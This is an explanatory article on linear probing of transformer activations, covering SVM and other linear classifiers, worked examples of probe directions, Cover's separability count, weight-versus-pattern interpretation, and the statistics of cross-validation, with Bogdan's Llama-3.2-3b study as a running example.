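# Linear Probes with Support Vector Machines and Cross-Validation: Reading Variables from Transformer Layers

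## Reading a variable from a transformer layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to predict a chosen variable, such as whether a word is a noun or whether an object mentioned in a text is edible. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing as one of the prominent methods for analysing neural models of language, but with several known limitations. Researchers often use a support vector machine (SVM) as the classifier, which places its boundary so that the gap between two classes is as wide as possible. They score the probe by cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside part of the data, training on the rest and testing on the part set aside. A high score means that the internal numbers predict the variable, but it is much harder to establish anything further,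 such as whether the network relies on the variable when it produces text.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "An apple" might become "An" and "apple", while a rarer noun might split into three or four tokens. The model assigns each token a starting vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that all have the same structure. Llama-3.2-3b, a small open model from Meta, has 28 layers, and its vectors have 3,072 entries.

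Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block carries information between positions: for every token it computes a set of weights over the token positions, then adds up vectors derived from those positions in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward block applies the same nonlinear function to every position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector that enters it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, each block adds its output to what is already there. For the vector h at one token position, a layer computes

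h′ = h + attention output

h_new = h′ + feed-forward output

The running vector h is the residual stream. Because every step is an addition, the stream after layer 20 equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all forty blocks in the first twenty layers. (The equations of Barez and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, to keep the notation simple.)

A researcher can therefore record three vectors of length d at each layer and position: the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output. The word "activation" covers any of them. The choice affects which variables a probe can read, because a block's output contains only what that block added, while the residual stream accumulates these outputs across layers. A probe on the residual stream at layer 20 may still be able to read a variable that a block wrote at layer 3, even if the layers in between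 did nothing with it.

### From texts to a table of activations

A text of ten tokens has ten activations at every layer, and a probe needs one per text. In Llama and similar models, the activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The activation at "An" is therefore identical for "An apple" and "An axe", and no probe could use it to tell the two objects apart. Only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text, which makes it a frequent choice. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a study of Google's Gemma-3-27B, used a variant of this, recording the activation at the marker that opens the model's turn, which is the same token for every task. The other common option is to average the activations over several tokens, such as all the pieces of one noun.

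With the position settled, the data for one layer form a table. It has n rows, one per item (a text together with its label), and d columns, one per entry of the activation, plus a column for the label. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The probe predicts "edible" if s is above zero and "not edible" otherwise. The weights are the same for all items, and together they form a vector with d entries, called the probe direction. In a made-up example, d = 3, the weights are (0.5, 1, 2) and b = −0.4.

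| Text | Activation | Label | Score s | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carrot | (0, 0.5, 1) | edible | 2.1 | edible |
| An apple | (2, −1, 0.5) | edible | 0.6 | edible |
| A candle | (1, 0.8, 0) | not edible | 0.9 | edible |
| A chair | (−1, 0.1, 0.2) | not edible | −0.4 | not edible |
| A hammer | (1, −2, 0.2) | not edible | −1.5 | not edible |

The researcher chooses and labels texts, runs the model on each one, and stores the activations of every layer. The researcher then fits a separate classifier to each layer's activations and scores it on items not used to fit it. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, followed this procedure with 215 prompts from 16 task categories, training 128 probes across the layers of four models.

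The last step needs unseen items because activations have so many dimensions. With 250 items and 3,072 weights, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. A single split into training and test data is enough when data are plentiful. The Gemma study trained on 10,000 tasks and collected 4,000 new ones for evaluation, half for choosing a setting of the probe and half for the final test. With only a few hundred items, researchers usually use cross-validation, in which every item is used for both training and testing at different times.

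In Belinkov's formal description of the procedure, a score depends on the model, the model's training data, the probe, and the labelled data set the researcher assembled for the probe. Two groups that probe the same layer for nominally the same variable can get different scores because one group wrote longer texts for its data set.

### Three ways to score a probe

Accuracy is the share of items that the probe labels correctly. In the table it is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. If 60 of 300 objects are edible, a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts "not edible" is still 80% accurate.

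Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing accuracy within each class and averaging the two. The probe that always predicts "not edible" gets 0% of the edible objects right and 100% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A probe that gets 42 of the 60 edible objects right (70%) and 216 of the 240 others (90%) has a balanced accuracy of 80%. Its plain accuracy is 86%, only six points higher than that of the first probe, which ignores the activations.

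Both measures depend on the probe's threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score s than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The table has two edible and three inedible objects, which gives six pairs of one edible and one inedible object. The carrot outscores all three inedible objects, and the apple outscores the chair and the hammer but not the candle, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If b were larger by 5, the probe would classify every object as edible and its accuracy would drop to 40%, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the scores would not change. A probe whose scores are unrelated to the labels has an expected AUC of 0.5. A high AUC with poor accuracy usually means that the direction is informative but the threshold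 is in the wrong place.

### Where the method comes from

Neuroscientists used this method on brain data before transformers existed. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through blood oxygen, in many small volumes called voxels. The conventional analysis tests each voxel separately for a difference in signal between conditions. In the early 2000s, researchers began to work in the opposite direction, which they called decoding. They treated the pattern across many voxels as one vector and trained a classifier, often a linear SVM, to predict from it what the person in the scanner was seeing or doing. Hebart, Görgen and Haynes (2015) explain in *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* that a classifier can combine weak signals from many voxels and use the way they vary together, so it detects differences that no single voxel shows.

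Linear probing took its scoring method from fMRI research, along with the classifier. In the standard scheme that Hebart and colleagues describe, the classifier trains on all scanning runs but one and predicts the conditions in the run left out. The researcher repeats this for each run and averages the accuracies. Hebart and colleagues also warn that a classifier's predictive power drops when there are far more voxels than brain images, a problem that also arises with language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) names these fMRI methods as a main inspiration for linear probes.

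For neural networks, Belinkov traces the idea to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name "probe" and the practice of fitting one linear classifier per layer come mainly from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They studied image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a machine, which must not influence what they measure. In ResNet-50, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images. The error fell almost continuously with depth, to 31% at the deepest layer they probed.

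A layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer it was computed from, so whatever the last layer reveals about a lion in the picture was already in the pixels. Alain and Bengio distinguish the amount of information from its form. The pixels determine whether there is a lion, but detecting it with a weighted sum requires the entries of a late layer rather than the pixel values. A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum can recover a variable from a layer. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks the information, since a more flexible classifier might still find it.

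### The running example

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) applied the same method to word meanings in Llama-3.2-3b. Paul Bogdan, then at Duke University, has a background in neuroscience, and the design resembles a brain decoding study with a language model in place of a brain. The preprint dates from January 2025, and Bogdan also posted the work around March on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety.

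The labels come from a public data set for which volunteers saw the names of objects and listed features of each, such as "is edible" or "is a fruit" for an apple. Bogdan kept 300 of the objects with the most features and 20 of the most common features. A label of 1 means that volunteers listed the feature for that object. An edible object that nobody described as edible would be labeled 0, so some of a probe's apparent errors may come from such labels.

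For each object, Bogdan gave Llama-3.2-3b a two-word text such as "An apple" and recorded the activations at the noun. These were the residual stream entering each layer and the outputs of the layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. If the noun had several tokens, he averaged their activations, because informal checks suggested that this worked better than using only the last token. He then trained SVMs for each combination of property, layer and kind of activation, using six-fold cross-validation. He split the 300 objects into six parts of 50, and for each part he trained an SVM on the other 250 objects and tested it on that part. With 20 properties, 28 layers and three kinds of activation, this gave 1,680 accuracies, each averaged over six SVMs.

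Probe accuracy on the residual stream, averaged over the 20 properties, peaks early, in layers 2 to 7. Further experiments probe for relations between two objects and analogies among four, and repeat several of the tests on a model with 80 layers.

Bogdan leaves out some details that affect how to interpret the results. He says the layers encode information "linearly", which suggests a linear SVM, but he does not give the type of SVM or its settings. He also does not say what share of the objects has each property. If only 30 of the 300 objects had some property, a probe that always answered "no" would be 90% accurate. This matters less when comparing layers, because every layer is tested on the same objects and labels, so such a probe would score the same at each one.

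### Decodable, stored, used

Bogdan treats high accuracy as a sign that a layer expresses the information in a label. Others write that a layer encodes, represents or contains a variable. Belinkov objects that such terms often appear without a precise definition. This matters because researchers use the same score to support claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the variable is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the layer's activations better than chance on new items. This claim is about prediction, so properly run cross-validation can test it directly.

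A variable is stored in a layer if the layer's activations change with it even when its correlates stay fixed. For example, edible objects are more likely than inedible ones to be plants. If a layer's activations separated plants from everything else but held no other information about food, a probe for "edible" would still score well above chance on a list like Bogdan's, and edibility would be decodable from that layer without being stored in it.

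A variable is used if it is stored and changing it in the activations changes what the model does. Probing alone cannot show that a variable is used because, as Belinkov explains, the researcher trains the probe after the model is finished, and analysing the saved activations no longer involves the model's own task. Neuroscientists have the same problem. Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025), in *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, note that voxel patterns can carry information about a stimulus that the brain does not use for behaviour. With a language model, at least, an experimenter can change an activation while the model runs and observe the effect on the output.

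*Understanding Large Language Models* reports a linear classifier that, after some preprocessing, separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on test data, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. This is good evidence that truth is decodable from layer 12 for statements like those in the test set. The paper also concludes that the model is already "determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle layers, even when its final answer is false. That is a claim about the model's own processing, and the probe's accuracy doesn't establish it, because the probe would have scored the same if no later layer used the direction it found.

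## The support vector machine and other linear classifiers

A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b, where w·h is the sum of the entries of the activation h, weighted by w. The activations that score zero form a flat boundary between the probe's two predictions. This boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. If one hyperplane separates the training items without error, infinitely many others do too, because a small enough tilt leaves every item on the correct side. The SVM and other linear classifiers choose among these boundaries in different ways, so they return different probe directions.

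### The widest gap

Let y = +1 for positive items and y = −1 for negative ones. The probe classifies item i correctly when y_i s_i is above zero. The distance from an activation to the boundary is |s| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies every score by ten but does not move the boundary. The SVM removes this ambiguity by requiring that the items nearest the boundary have scores of exactly +1 and −1. Those items then lie at a distance of 1/‖w‖, which is the margin, and the empty band between the classes is 2/‖w‖ wide. The widest band therefore belongs to the shortest weight vector:

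minimise ‖w‖ subject to y_i (w·h_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training item i

This is the hard-margin SVM. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) defines it the same way but without the constant b.

The hard-margin version has no solution when the classes overlap, and a single mislabelled object can push its boundary into an odd position. The soft-margin SVM permits violations at a price C:

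minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y_i s_i)

The term max(0, 1 − y_i s_i) is the hinge loss. A positive item with a score of 1.7 has a loss of 0. With a score of 0.4 its loss is 0.6, although it is on the correct side, and with a score of −0.5 its loss is 1.5. A large C penalizes violations heavily and brings the solution close to the hard-margin one, while a small C gives a wide band with many items inside it. Researchers usually choose C by running another cross-validation within the training items.

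The solution has the form w = Σ α_i y_i h_i, where each α_i lies between 0 and C. Items outside the band on the correct side have α_i = 0, and deleting them would not change the probe. The items on the edge of the band or on the wrong side of that edge are the support vectors. Because w is a weighted sum of training activations, a probe trained on 250 items lies in the space those 250 activations span. It has no component in the other 2,800 or so dimensions of a Llama-3.2-3b activation, so variation in those dimensions does not affect its output.

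### Two directions with the same accuracy

Suppose an activation has only two entries. The positive items are (1, 0) and (1, 4), and the negative items are (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). For (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the hard-margin constraints are w₁ + b ≥ 1 and w₁ − b ≥ 1, and adding them gives w₁ ≥ 1. The shortest w that satisfies this is (1, 0). With b = 0, it also satisfies the constraints for the other two items, so it is the SVM solution, and the band is 2 wide.

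A much simpler classifier subtracts the mean of the negative items from the mean of the positive ones. The means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the difference points along (1, 2). The four items have scores h₁ + 2h₂ of 1, 9, −1 and −9, so a threshold of 0, halfway between the means, classifies them all correctly. The empty band along this direction is only 0.89 wide.

Both probes are 100% accurate, but their directions are 63 degrees apart (cosine 1/√5, or 0.45). Accuracy on these items therefore does not determine a direction. The SVM would classify a new item at (1, −1) as positive, while the difference of means would classify it as negative.

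The SVM's own direction also depends on C:

| Price C | SVM weights | Angle to (1, 0) | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | (1, 0) | 0° | 100% |
| 0.1 | (0.25, 0.19) | 37° | 100% |
| 1/36 or less | a multiple of (1, 2) | 63° | 100% |

When C is very small, all four items fall inside the band and each has α_i = C. The weight vector is then C times the difference between the sum of the positive items and the sum of the negative items. If the classes are the same size, this vector points along the difference of means, so lowering C gradually turns the SVM into the difference-of-means classifier. Changing C can move the SVM's direction by tens of degrees, so a published direction is incomplete without its C.

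### Standardising the entries

The penalty on ‖w‖ treats all weights alike, although the entries of an activation may have very different scales. An entry that varies by about 100 between items can shift the score by 100 with a weight of 1, whereas an entry that varies by 0.01 would need a weight of 10,000. The SVM therefore relies more on entries with larger scales, whether or not they are informative. To prevent this, researchers standardise each entry by subtracting its mean over the training items and dividing by its standard deviation. The drawback is that entries containing almost nothing but noise end up on the same scale as the rest.

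Standardising also changes what the weights mean. If v_j is the weight of entry j after standardising and σ_j is the entry's standard deviation, the weight for the original activation is v_j/σ_j. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) makes this conversion before comparing directions. In the four-item example, the standard deviations are 1 and 2.83. The difference of means is (2, 1.41) after standardising, and converting it back gives (2, 0.5). This direction is 14 degrees from the SVM direction, compared with 63 degrees without standardising.

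The effect of C depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten has the same effect on the SVM as multiplying C by a hundred. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth because every block adds to it, so using one value of C for all layers without standardising regularises the probes on early layers more strongly. Bogdan mentions normalising the activations only for an experiment on animals and their food. If he didn't normalise them elsewhere, this effect could explain part of the difference in accuracy between layers.

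### Cover's count

In the 1960s Thomas Cover worked out how often a hyperplane can separate items whose labels are random. Mehlig (2019), in *Artifical Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives the result. Take n points in general position, assign each a label by tossing a coin, and let m be the number of adjustable weights. The probability that some hyperplane separates the two classes is

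P(n, m) = (½)ⁿ⁻¹ · Σ (n−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to m − 1

if n is greater than m, and 1 otherwise. A probe with a constant b has m = d + 1. General position means that the points have no special alignment. In a plane, no three may lie on one line.

For four points in a plane, n = 4 and m = 3, and the formula gives ⅛ · (1 + 3 + 3) = 7/8, so lines can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The probability falls as points are added and is exactly one half at n = 2m. When m is large, it drops sharply around 2m points, from almost one to almost zero.

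In each fold of Bogdan's experiment, n is 250 and m is 3,073. Because n is smaller than m, the probability is 1. There are about 10⁷⁵ ways to label 250 objects as edible or not, and a separating hyperplane exists for each, including those that mark a hammer as edible and an apple as inedible. An SVM with a large enough C will find one that fits whichever labelling it is given. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the layer distinguishes edible objects from others. Bogdan would have needed about 6,100 training objects for half of all labellings to be impossible to fit.

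The result depends on the activations being in general position. For 250 items in 3,072 dimensions, this condition fails if one activation is a weighted average of others, where the weights may be negative. It therefore fails if two items have identical activations, as "An apple" and "An axe" do at the word "An".

### Five linear classifiers

The other common linear probes use the same kind of score but compute the weights differently. In the table, μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means, and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary together among items of the same class. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the items it gives an 80% probability of being positive are positive.

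| Classifier | How it obtains w | With fewer items than dimensions | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Minimises hinge loss plus a penalty on ‖w‖² | One solution for each C | Scores are not probabilities |
| Logistic regression | Minimises Σ log(1 + e^(−y s)), usually plus a penalty on ‖w‖² | Without a penalty, the weights grow without limit | Gives probabilities, which are too extreme if the penalty is weak |
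| Ridge regression | Minimises Σ (y − s)² plus λ‖w‖² | One solution for each λ above zero | Scores are not probabilities |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Computes Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) | Σ has no inverse, so it needs a correction | Gives good probabilities if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance |
| Difference of means | Computes μ₊ − μ₋ | Always works | Scores are not probabilities |

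A researcher who needs probabilities from an SVM can fit a one-variable logistic regression to its scores on held-out items, a procedure called Platt scaling. Computing accuracy or AUC does not require this step. Ridge regression also handles labels with more than two values. Bogdan used it to predict people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how likely they would be to find an object in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm.

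LDA is the best of the five when its assumptions hold. The signal-to-noise ratio of a direction w is the distance between the class means along w divided by the within-class standard deviation along w. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) restates the textbook result that the LDA direction maximises this ratio. If the scores within each class are Gaussian, the AUC equals Φ(ratio/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) proves that for Gaussian classes with equal covariance, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can achieve a higher AUC than LDA.

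The same formula gives an AUC of 0.92 for a ratio of 2 and 0.998 for a ratio of 4. Hai and Li measured ratios of roughly 8 to 40 for sentence pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". Every ratio in that range gives an AUC that rounds to 1, so the AUC cannot distinguish a layer with a ratio of 8 from one with a ratio of 40.

With 250 items and 3,072 dimensions, some directions show no variation within the classes, so the LDA formula would divide by zero. The usual correction, shrinkage, adds a small amount to each entry's variance in Σ. In the four-item example, the first entry does not vary within either class. Adding 0.1 to both variances gives weights of (20, 0.98), which point less than 3 degrees away from the SVM direction.

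### Where the classifiers coincide

Logistic regression without a penalty tends towards the SVM solution when the classes are separable. Once a boundary has every training item on the correct side, doubling all the weights lowers the logistic loss further, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector. As the scores grow, the loss of each item shrinks roughly as e^(−y s), and the items closest to the boundary soon account for nearly all of the remaining loss. Further steps therefore mostly improve the position of those items, and the vector's direction approaches the one with the widest margin. Ardeshir and colleagues cite this result as one reason to study the hard-margin SVM. Convergence is slow, however, so a probe trained for a few hundred steps may still be far from the SVM solution.

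Ardeshir and colleagues study when the SVM coincides with least squares, which is ridge regression with a vanishing penalty. The SVM requires y_i s_i ≥ 1 for every item. When there are enough dimensions to fit the labels exactly, least squares gives the shortest w with y_i s_i = 1 for every item. If every training item is a support vector, all the SVM's inequalities become equalities and the two problems have the same solution. In the four-item example, all four items lie on the edge of the band, so least squares also returns (1, 0).

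For activations whose entries are independent Gaussians with equal variance, they prove that the change occurs at around d = 2n log n. With n = 250 this is about 2,760 dimensions, slightly fewer than the 3,072 of Llama-3.2-3b. Bogdan's SVMs still may not have been least-squares probes, because the entries of real activations are correlated and have unequal variances. For unequal variances, the known guarantee replaces d with the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. If the largest were a tenth of the total, this ratio would be 10. A researcher can check whether a given SVM is a least-squares probe by counting its support vectors.

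### Comparisons on language-model activations

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained SVMs, logistic regressions and difference-of-means probes on the same activations from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The probes had to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones in two datasets, one of 4,997 questions from Twitter and one of 971 from Reddit. The SVM and logistic regression directions were nearly identical, with a cosine close to 1 across layers, and the two probes ranked the questions in almost the same order.

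The difference of means gave a different direction from the other two classifiers, with cosines mostly below 0.7 on the Twitter data and about 0.5 on the Reddit data. On Twitter its AUC was lower, around 0.8 in the deeper layers against 0.85 to 0.9 for the trained classifiers, while on Reddit the gap was small. Two probes with similar AUCs could still rank the questions differently. Of the questions in at least one probe's top fifth, only about a quarter were in the top fifth of both.

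Yao and colleagues had first reduced the activations to the 64 directions along which they varied most, so their probes had far more training items than dimensions. Classifiers can agree much less without that step. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models resolve conflicting instructions, compared logistic regression, the difference of means, and a version of the difference of means that corrects for covariance, as LDA does. All three separated the classes cleanly. The average cosine between logistic regression and the corrected version was 0.30. The plain difference of means had average cosines of 0.07 and 0.02 with the other two. Two random directions in several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02.

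Probes with such low cosines can still behave similarly. The cosine is a poor measure of this because it counts all dimensions equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary and the weights make little difference. Ying and colleagues recommend weighting the dimensions by the covariance of the test data. The result, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the four-item example, the ordinary cosine between the SVM and the difference of means is 0.45, but their scores (1, 1, −1, −1 and 1, 9, −1, −9) have a correlation of 0.78.

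Ying and colleagues tested whether either measure could predict transfer, meaning how well a probe trained on one data set works on another. They trained logistic regressions on 24 data sets and compared each probe with one trained on the target data. The covariance-weighted cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variance in AUC under every condition, and the ordinary cosine for as little as 6%. Replacing the logistic probe trained on the target data with an LDA probe made almost no difference. Replacing it with a difference-of-means probe lowered the share of variance explained by the covariance-weighted cosine from 98% to 79% in the main experiment.

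One clear advantage of the difference of means is that its direction is more repeatable. *Concept Direction Reliability* divided its topics into halves twenty times and measured how well directions from the two halves agreed. For English text in one small model, read at the last token, the agreement was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for logistic regression. With activations averaged over tokens, it was 0.72 and 0.18. The study used a fixed penalty and did not search for the layers where logistic regression was most stable, so a better-tuned probe might narrow the gap. The result still makes sense, because a mean averages out noise over all items, while a trained classifier also uses small differences in covariance that cannot be estimated precisely from a few hundred items.

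Switching between an SVM and logistic regression therefore seems to change little, at least when both have a similar penalty. The difference of means gives a considerably different direction and often a somewhat lower AUC. For transfer, the training data probably matters more than the classifier. When Yao and colleagues trained probes on one collection and tested them on the other, the AUC was 0.7 to 0.8, but probes trained on different collections often shared less than a fifth of their top-ranked questions.

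The strength of the penalty deserves at least as much attention as the choice of classifier. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI trained logistic regressions on GPT-4o activations to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and sentiment. The best setting was C = 0.001, a very strong penalty, and it made no noticeable difference whether they penalised squared or absolute weights. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also used a strong penalty, with λ = 200 in a ridge classifier for each layer. Neither value is a sensible default for other work, because the effect of a given penalty depends on the scale of the activations.

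Even the training algorithm can affect a probe's accuracy. The research group EleutherAI trained probes on averaged activations from two small Gemma models and got better accuracy with the LBFGS optimiser than with AdamW, which is more common for neural networks. A penalised logistic regression has only one best solution, which any optimiser would reach if it ran long enough on the same objective, so the AdamW training presumably stopped too early or applied the penalty differently.

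### What a weighted sum cannot read

One reason to restrict probes to weighted sums is that each attention or feed-forward block in a transformer begins by computing many of them, when it multiplies a rescaled copy of the residual stream by matrices. If a linear probe can read a variable, the next block could therefore pick it up in a single step. A linear probe also yields a direction that an experimenter can add or remove, and its training has one best solution. Researchers still disagree over whether a more complex probe would describe a layer more accurately.

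In several cases, the more complex probe is barely more accurate than a linear one. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) trained probes on six models to identify which of five languages a text was in. On average, a small neural network was less than one percentage point more accurate than a linear probe. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) found that both kinds of probe read relations such as "above" and "left" from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct almost perfectly. When both are close to 100%, though, the comparison can only show that a linear probe is sufficient for those texts, not whether the model also codes the variable nonlinearly.

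A linear probe cannot correctly classify every case of an exclusive-or, a variable that is true when exactly one of two features is present. Suppose that a layer has one entry that is +1 for edible objects and −1 for others, and a second that is +1 for large objects and −1 for small ones. The target is "edible or large, but not both", so the positive items are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the negative items are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each pair, the weights cancel when the two scores are added, leaving 2b, where b is the bias. A correct probe would need the sum to be above zero for the positive pair and below zero for the negative pair, which is impossible because the sums are equal. Of the sixteen ways to label these four points, a line can separate all but this one and its reverse.

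The activations in this example determine the target exactly, yet every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5. Both classes have the same mean, (0, 0). Reading the variable requires a nonlinear step, such as multiplying the two entries. A feed-forward block can perform that step and write the result to the residual stream along a separate direction, where a linear probe can read it.

One of Bogdan's experiments has this structure. Llama-3.2-3b received texts such as "A leaf and a deer", and the SVM predicted whether the animal would eat the food. The answer is yes for a herbivore with a plant or a carnivore with meat, and no for the two mixed pairs. If a layer coded only the type of animal and the type of food, each along its own direction, no linear probe could read the answer. Accuracy peaked at layer 10, while accuracy for properties of single objects peaked earlier, in layers 2 to 7. This fits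 the idea that the model first represents the two types and then combines them.

Poor linear accuracy does not prove that a code is nonlinear, however. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) reports that ridge probes did worse than chance in the later layers. The researchers suspected a nonlinear mapping, switched to an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, and took its better results as confirmation. But the switch also replaced squared error with hinge loss, and a linear SVM would have shown how much the change of loss alone contributed. A nonlinear code also does not by itself explain scores below chance. On an exclusive-or, a linear probe scores at chance when all four combinations appear in both the training and test data. It scores below chance on a combination missing from the training data, because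 a probe trained on the other three extrapolates to the wrong answer for the fourth.

### Weights and patterns

The probe direction is not necessarily the direction in which the model encodes the variable, though researchers often treat it as such. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why. Its simplest example has two measurement channels. Channel 1 contains the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and channel 2 contains only the disturbance. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Channel 2 therefore gets a weight as large as channel 1's, even though it contains nothing about the signal.

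An irrelevant channel can even receive the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only channel 1 differs between the classes. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and LDA gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 because adding channel 2 cancels noise in channel 1. The correlation between score and label rises from 0.83 with channel 1 alone to 0.92 with both.

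Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish two vectors. The filter w is the set of weights that extracts the variable from the data. The pattern a describes how the data change when the extracted variable changes. For a single probe,

a ∝ Σ_h w

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the activations over all items, with both classes together. Each entry of a is proportional to the covariance between one entry of the activation and the probe's score. Applied to the LDA weights (1, 2), the formula gives a pattern along (1, 0), which correctly identifies channel 1 as the only one that carries the signal. The conversion works for any linear classifier, and *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to the weights of SVMs trained on brain scans. Weights and pattern point the same way if the entries of the activation are uncorrelated and have equal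 variance, which is not true of real activations.

The formula also explains the 63-degree angle between the two probes in the four-item example. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 8), and multiplying it by the SVM weights (1, 0) gives (1, 2), the direction of the difference of means. The SVM direction is therefore the filter, and the difference of means is the pattern. The second entry differs between the classes by 4 on average, but the SVM gives it zero weight because the first entry separates the items without noise.

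A researcher can use the weights to predict labels, but needs the pattern to see which entries of a layer vary with edibility, or to push an activation the way it would naturally move if the object became edible. The pattern reflects only covariance, so it also includes whatever correlates with edibility in the data, such as being a plant.

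## What cross-validation measures

Cross-validation estimates how accurately a probe would label items outside its training set. With a few hundred items, the estimate can easily be five percentage points too high or too low. It is also biased upwards if the researcher uses the test results to choose a layer or a penalty and then reports the best score.

### The k-fold procedure

The researcher shuffles the n items and divides them into k folds of equal size. For each fold, the researcher trains a probe on the other k − 1 folds and uses it to predict the labels in the fold left out. After k turns, every item has one prediction, made by a probe that never saw its label. Let e_i be 1 if the prediction for item i is wrong and 0 if it is right. The cross-validated error rate is

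error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n) / n

and the accuracy is 1 minus this. In Bogdan's experiment, k is 6 and each fold has 50 objects. If the six probes for one property at one layer got 41, 44, 39, 43, 45 and 40 objects right, the accuracy would be 252/300, or 84%.

The researcher can compute one AUC per fold and average them, or pool all n scores and compute a single AUC. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which fits probes to two language models on tasks such as school mathematics problems, pools the scores of five folds. Pooling can distort the AUC when the signal is weak, because it compares scores from different probes, whose constants b differ slightly.

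### The average probe and the probe in hand

Cross-validation produces k slightly different probes, and the researcher often trains one more on all n items to obtain a single probe direction. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) shows that the cross-validated accuracy is better understood as the average accuracy of the probes that the same method would produce from other samples of the same size, rather than as the accuracy of this final probe.

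Their proof covers least squares without a penalty, on data that follow a linear model with Gaussian noise of constant variance. For a given set of features, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, because the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the true error depends only on the fitted weights, and the residuals and weights are independent in this setting. An unusually low cross-validated error therefore doesn't indicate that the fitted model is better than usual.

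The proof does not extend to SVMs. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the two errors, and in an experiment with a penalty, the estimate tracked the true error weakly. *Estimating misclassification error* advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of a particular trained classifier.

The average is usually what matters for a claim about a layer, because the claim should not depend on which 300 objects were on the list. A researcher who wants to use a specific probe, for instance to monitor a model, should test that probe on separate items.

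### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the e_i divided by √n. This formula treats the n results as independent, but each item is used once for testing and k − 1 times for training. In six-fold cross-validation with 300 objects, any two training sets share 200 of their 250 objects, and one mislabelled object affects five of the six probes.

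Let a₁ be the variance of a single e_i, a₂ the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two errors in different folds. The variance of the error rate is

a₁/n + a₂ · (n/k − 1)/n + a₃ · (n − n/k)/n

The usual formula keeps only the first term. For 300 items and an accuracy of 75%, a₁ is 0.1875, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points. If a₂ and a₃ are both 0.001, a correlation of about 0.005 between any two errors, the standard error rises to 4.0 points. The increase is this large because there are almost 45,000 pairs of items.

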